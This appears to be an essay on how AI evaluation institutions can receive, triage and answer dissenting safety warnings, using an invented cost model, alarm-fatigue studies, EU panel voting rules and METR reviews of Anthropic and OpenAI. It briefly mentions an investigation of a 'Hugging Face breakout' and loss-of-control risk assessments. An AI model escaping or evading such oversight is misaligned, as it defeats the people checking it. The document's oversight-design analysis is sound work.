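An employee who reports a danger may have to reveal a company's secrets. Limiting who may receive the report protects those secrets more directly than setting a high threshold for how severe the danger must be. A high threshold reduces how often secrets are revealed, but telling a regulator about a moderate danger needn't reveal more than telling it about a catastrophe. Federal trade-secret law already lets employees give secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't protect someone who reveals them to report a lawful danger.

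Employees may also misuse protection to save their jobs, as many did in the Hamburg experiment when a rule protected anyone who reported. A severity threshold does little to stop this, because a liar can allege a catastrophe as easily as a minor fault. The EU directive instead requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports, but it protects people who had reasonable grounds and turned out to be wrong. This approach better suits a reviewer who honestly thinks there is a 30 percent chance of danger.

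The remaining worry is that officials would receive too many warnings to read. Harrison compared two responses. The Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organisation accepts formal objections only about "serious operational or legal concerns" or substantive flaws in the process. Senior NRC managers wanted to keep accepting dissents without such a limit, and to match the effort spent on each one to the importance of the issue. The NRC's two procedures together received about 18 dissents a year, so the lack of a limit doesn't seem to have overwhelmed the agency, though fear of reprisal may have helped keep the number down.

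## How should an evaluation institution price and protect a divergent assessment?

An AI evaluation body might receive about as many dissents as the NRC, perhaps a couple of dozen a year. Whether it should make dissents harder to file depends on what an investigation costs, how much harm a missed warning would do, and how many investigations its staff have time for.

### A fee, a queue and a first look

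In an invented example, an institution evaluates 200 models a year, and 4 of them have a serious flaw that the majority overlooks. When dissent is free, reviewers flag 3.6 of the 4 on average, along with 19.6 of the 196 sound models. A flat fee for dissenting reduces these to 1.6 correct warnings and 5.9 false alarms. An investigation costs 1 and always finds any flaw, while a missed flaw costs 100.

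With free dissent, the institution runs 23.2 investigations and has 0.4 misses, for a total cost of about 63. With the fee, it runs 7.5 investigations and has 2.4 misses, for a total of about 247. The fee saves almost 16 investigations but adds 2 misses, so it lowers the total only if a miss costs less than about 8 investigations. In this example, an institution that charges the fee would do better to ignore its reviewers and investigate all 200 models, which would cost 200.

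Defenders of the fee can reply that no institution has time to investigate everything. If the staff can investigate only 10 of the free reports a year and choose them at random, they find about 1.6 of the 4 flaws. The total is then about 255, slightly worse than with the fee.

Instead of choosing at random, they could have someone take a first look at each report. This would take 0.2 of the time of a full investigation, or one day if an investigation takes a working week. If the reader passes 95 percent of the correct warnings and 30 percent of the false ones, about nine reports go on to a full investigation, and the total falls to about 72.

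| | Investigations | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free dissent, no limit on investigations | 23.2 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Flat fee | 7.5 | 2.40 | 247 |
| Free dissent, 10 investigations chosen at random | 10.0 | 2.45 | 255 |
| Free dissent with a first look, at most 10 investigations | 9.3 | 0.58 | 72 |

So an institution that is short of time needs quick triage of reports before it needs a price. Triage would beat the fee even if it passed only half of the correct warnings.

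A fee would improve on the first look only if it deterred about two-thirds of the false alarms and no more than 6 percent of the correct warnings. Even a fee that deterred every false alarm would fall short if it also deterred more than 8 percent of the correct warnings. The fee in the example deters 56 percent of them. It does raise the share of warnings that are correct from 16 to 21 percent, whereas the British tribunal fees brought no similar improvement. A deposit that reviewers lose only when they are wrong would probably deter fewer correct warnings, but it would have to meet the same standard.

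An institution with time for 23 investigations should skip triage's first look, which would save some work but miss 0.18 real flaws a year. When staff have to choose reports at random, each extra investigation prevents misses worth about 15 on average, so hiring someone would be worthwhile even at many times the usual cost.

### Alarm fatigue

The calculation assumes that whoever takes the first look stays alert, which hospitals have learned not to count on. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reported 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units. Of the heart-rhythm alarms checked, 89 percent were false. Nurses who hear that many false alarms may respond slowly or turn the volume down.

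In a laboratory study of alarms of varying reliability, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. An overseer who did the same in the example would follow up 16 percent of the free reports, more or less at random, and find on average only 0.56 of the 4 flaws.

The fee would leave her worse off even if she is as prone to fatigue as the people in the laboratory. Fewer false alarms should make her more attentive, and each warning would be a little more believable, but the fee would also remove more than half of the correct warnings. She would follow up 21 percent of a much smaller number of warnings and find only 0.34 flaws.

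Rare problems are also easy to overlook. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for a target, they missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. An evaluation institution could mix invented reports in with real ones for the same reason.

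Fatigue is a minor worry if people write all the warnings, because reading 23 reports a year is far less tiring than listening to 187 alarms a day. It becomes serious if people's warnings are mixed with automated alerts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, user complaints, employee escalation and calls from regulators or the press as ways the company may learn of a safety incident, and staff assess them all under one response plan. If the same people read everything, an employee's careful warning could arrive after hundreds of meaningless alerts. Giving employee warnings to a separate reader would cost very little.

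### Free to speak, harder to stop a release

The example supports letting a reviewer make a first statement without anyone's permission or a finished demonstration. She would write down how likely she thinks the danger is, her main reason, and where to find the evidence.

The institution should require better evidence for stronger remedies, so it should ask for more before delaying a release than before opening a log. If missing a danger means a loss of 100 and investigating means a loss of 1, investigating is worthwhile once the probability of danger reaches about 1 percent. If delaying the release means a loss of 20 and would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile at 20 percent.

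The institution should also help collect that evidence. Otherwise, a reviewer could be stuck like the NASA engineers who needed photographs of Columbia to prove that the photographs were necessary.

The European Union's scientific panel on AI raises the number of votes instead of the standard of evidence. The panel's 60 experts took up their posts in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and they advise the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on the most capable models. The thresholds come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

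- At least three members can ask for a hearing, which the chair may then arrange.
- At least a third, or 20 of the 60, must agree before the panel can ask for a company's documents.
- A simple majority, or 31, must agree before the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model or require changes.

If 18 experts think a model is dangerous, they can neither formally alert the AI Office nor request the documents that might persuade the others. Requiring a majority is sensible when experts speak in the panel's name, and the Commission justifies it by the consequences for the company. But the threshold seems high for an alert, which only obliges the AI Office to consider acting. The panel also pays its experts only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so an expert who prepares an alert on her own initiative appears to go unpaid, which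 is a flat cost, though probably an unintended one.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* grades its disagreements by how much they matter, so a busy overseer can see where to start. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the company's main conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on part of the argument, and a critical one would probably change the conclusion. METR found three minor issues, four significant ones and no critical ones.

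They can also mislead her. METR wrote that without outside evidence about the model, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical. A company could therefore make an equally weak argument about its next model, with no outside evidence to make up for it.

The main objection to rising requirements is that they take time, and Thiokol's engineers had only about 15 hours before the Challenger launch. For a warning that arrives just before a release, the institution could allow a short automatic pause, perhaps three days, if the warning seems credible at first look. Someone might abuse this by saving objections for the last week, so it would make sense to allow only one pause per issue and to ask why the warning came so late.

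### What a dissenter should pay for

Reviewers should face consequences for inventing evidence or hiding a financial interest, but not for being outnumbered or for honestly warning of a danger that turns out not to exist.

Repeated error is a harder case. Ignoring reviewers after five false alarms would exclude many competent ones. In the example, only 16 percent of free warnings are correct, so a reviewer of ordinary ability has a 43 percent chance of getting her first five wrong. A fairer rule would compare the outcomes with the probabilities she gave. Five false alarms are unsurprising if she put each danger at 16 percent, but they are strong evidence of poor judgment if she put each at 90 percent. Even then, the institution could give her later reports lower priority and leave her pay and job unchanged.

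Managers can use a rule against bad faith to retaliate if they decide what counts as bad faith. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them. In it, they say the company was still developing its policies on outside collaboration while two of them were investigating the Hugging Face breakout. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI ever put that allegation to them. OpenAI maintains that they broke clear policies.

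Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but an institution can avoid a similar one by writing the rule down before anyone breaks it, telling the accused what the evidence is and letting someone the dissent doesn't threaten decide the case. The letter similarly asks OpenAI for clear instructions on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. But when rules are detailed, a manager can nearly always find one that a busy investigator has broken, so a minor breach of procedure shouldn't be enough to end someone's career.

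### A reply and a record

A dissenter also needs an answer. The EU's AI Office has two weeks to deal with a qualified alert, far less than the NRC's 135 business days. But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and if the office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The European Commission's regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert.

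A deadline can be met with an empty reply, as some users of the State Department's Dissent Channel complained. The institution could require the reply to address the dissenter's main reason and name the evidence that would change the decision. Reviewers could still write empty replies, but these would be easier to spot.

The exchange between METR and Anthropic in the spring of 2026 went better than that. METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. Anthropic's planned corrections addressed one significant issue and one minor one. Seven weeks is reasonable for careful work, but the model was already in use, so the review could improve the company's argument but could not affect the release.

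Inside companies, a minority view can go unrecorded and unanswered. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decision the group needs to make. The company documents the decision and the reasoning behind it, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. But the rules on decision-making include nothing about recording a member's disagreement, so the leadership and the board might never know if the group split four to three. The EU panel has no rule for minority opinions either, although its members could add one to its procedures.

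Attaching a short minority assessment to the main one would fix this. The board would always see it, and the institution would normally publish it. Publication makes the dissent harder to ignore and lets outside experts say whether they find it convincing.

Companies can reasonably object that publishing a minority assessment might reveal secrets or help attackers, and that in a small team everyone may know who wrote it. METR's practice partly answers the first objection. When METR examined Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report, it considered how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they were balanced fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies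 withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A minority assessment could carry the same kind of statement. The second objection is harder to answer, and the author should be able to keep her assessment internal if she prefers.

An outside evaluator that publishes an unwelcome assessment may need the company's cooperation for its next one. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, of which METR produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Access agreements would therefore need to run for a fixed period, so that a company couldn't end them because of a finding.

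### Who decides, and who keeps score

The people who want to release a model shouldn't decide whether a warning about it deserves an investigation. At OpenAI, the leaders who decide on releases also appoint the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, may ask for an external review of the company's risk reports. The Trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which urges it to do so next time. METR reviewed parts of the August report, but under agreements with Anthropic.

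An independent decision-maker would have biases too. If people blame her for every disaster and never for a delay, she will delay too much. She will also know less about the model than the people who built it. These are good reasons not to give her the final say on releases, but much weaker reasons to keep her from ordering an investigation. In the example, the loss is 1 if she orders an investigation by mistake, and could be 100 if the release team refuses one by mistake. She could therefore have the power to investigate and impose the short pause, while the leadership keeps the decision to release and has to explain it to the board in writing.

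Someone should later check whether each warning was right. Whoever rejects a warning should also have to write down a probability and a reason, because institutions tend to remember which reviewers raised false alarms and forget which managers rejected good warnings.

The institution will learn very little from outcomes alone, because in the example a correct warning is rejected at the first look only once every five or six years. It can learn faster by planting invented reports of realistic flaws. If it planted 40 and 38 passed the first look, the true pass rate would probably lie between 83 and 99 percent.

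A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra, is that AI companies don't usually make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it usefully records a justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If a dissenter wrote down her own conditions at the same time, an independent person could compare both lists with events a year later. Either side could protect itself by being vague, so someone would have to reject vague entries at the start.

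The dispute over Anthropic's research speed would have been easier to judge this way. METR called it "plausible" that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, a word that fits almost any outcome. If METR and Anthropic had each given a probability that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two, and had agreed on how to measure it, later data might have shown whose judgment was better.
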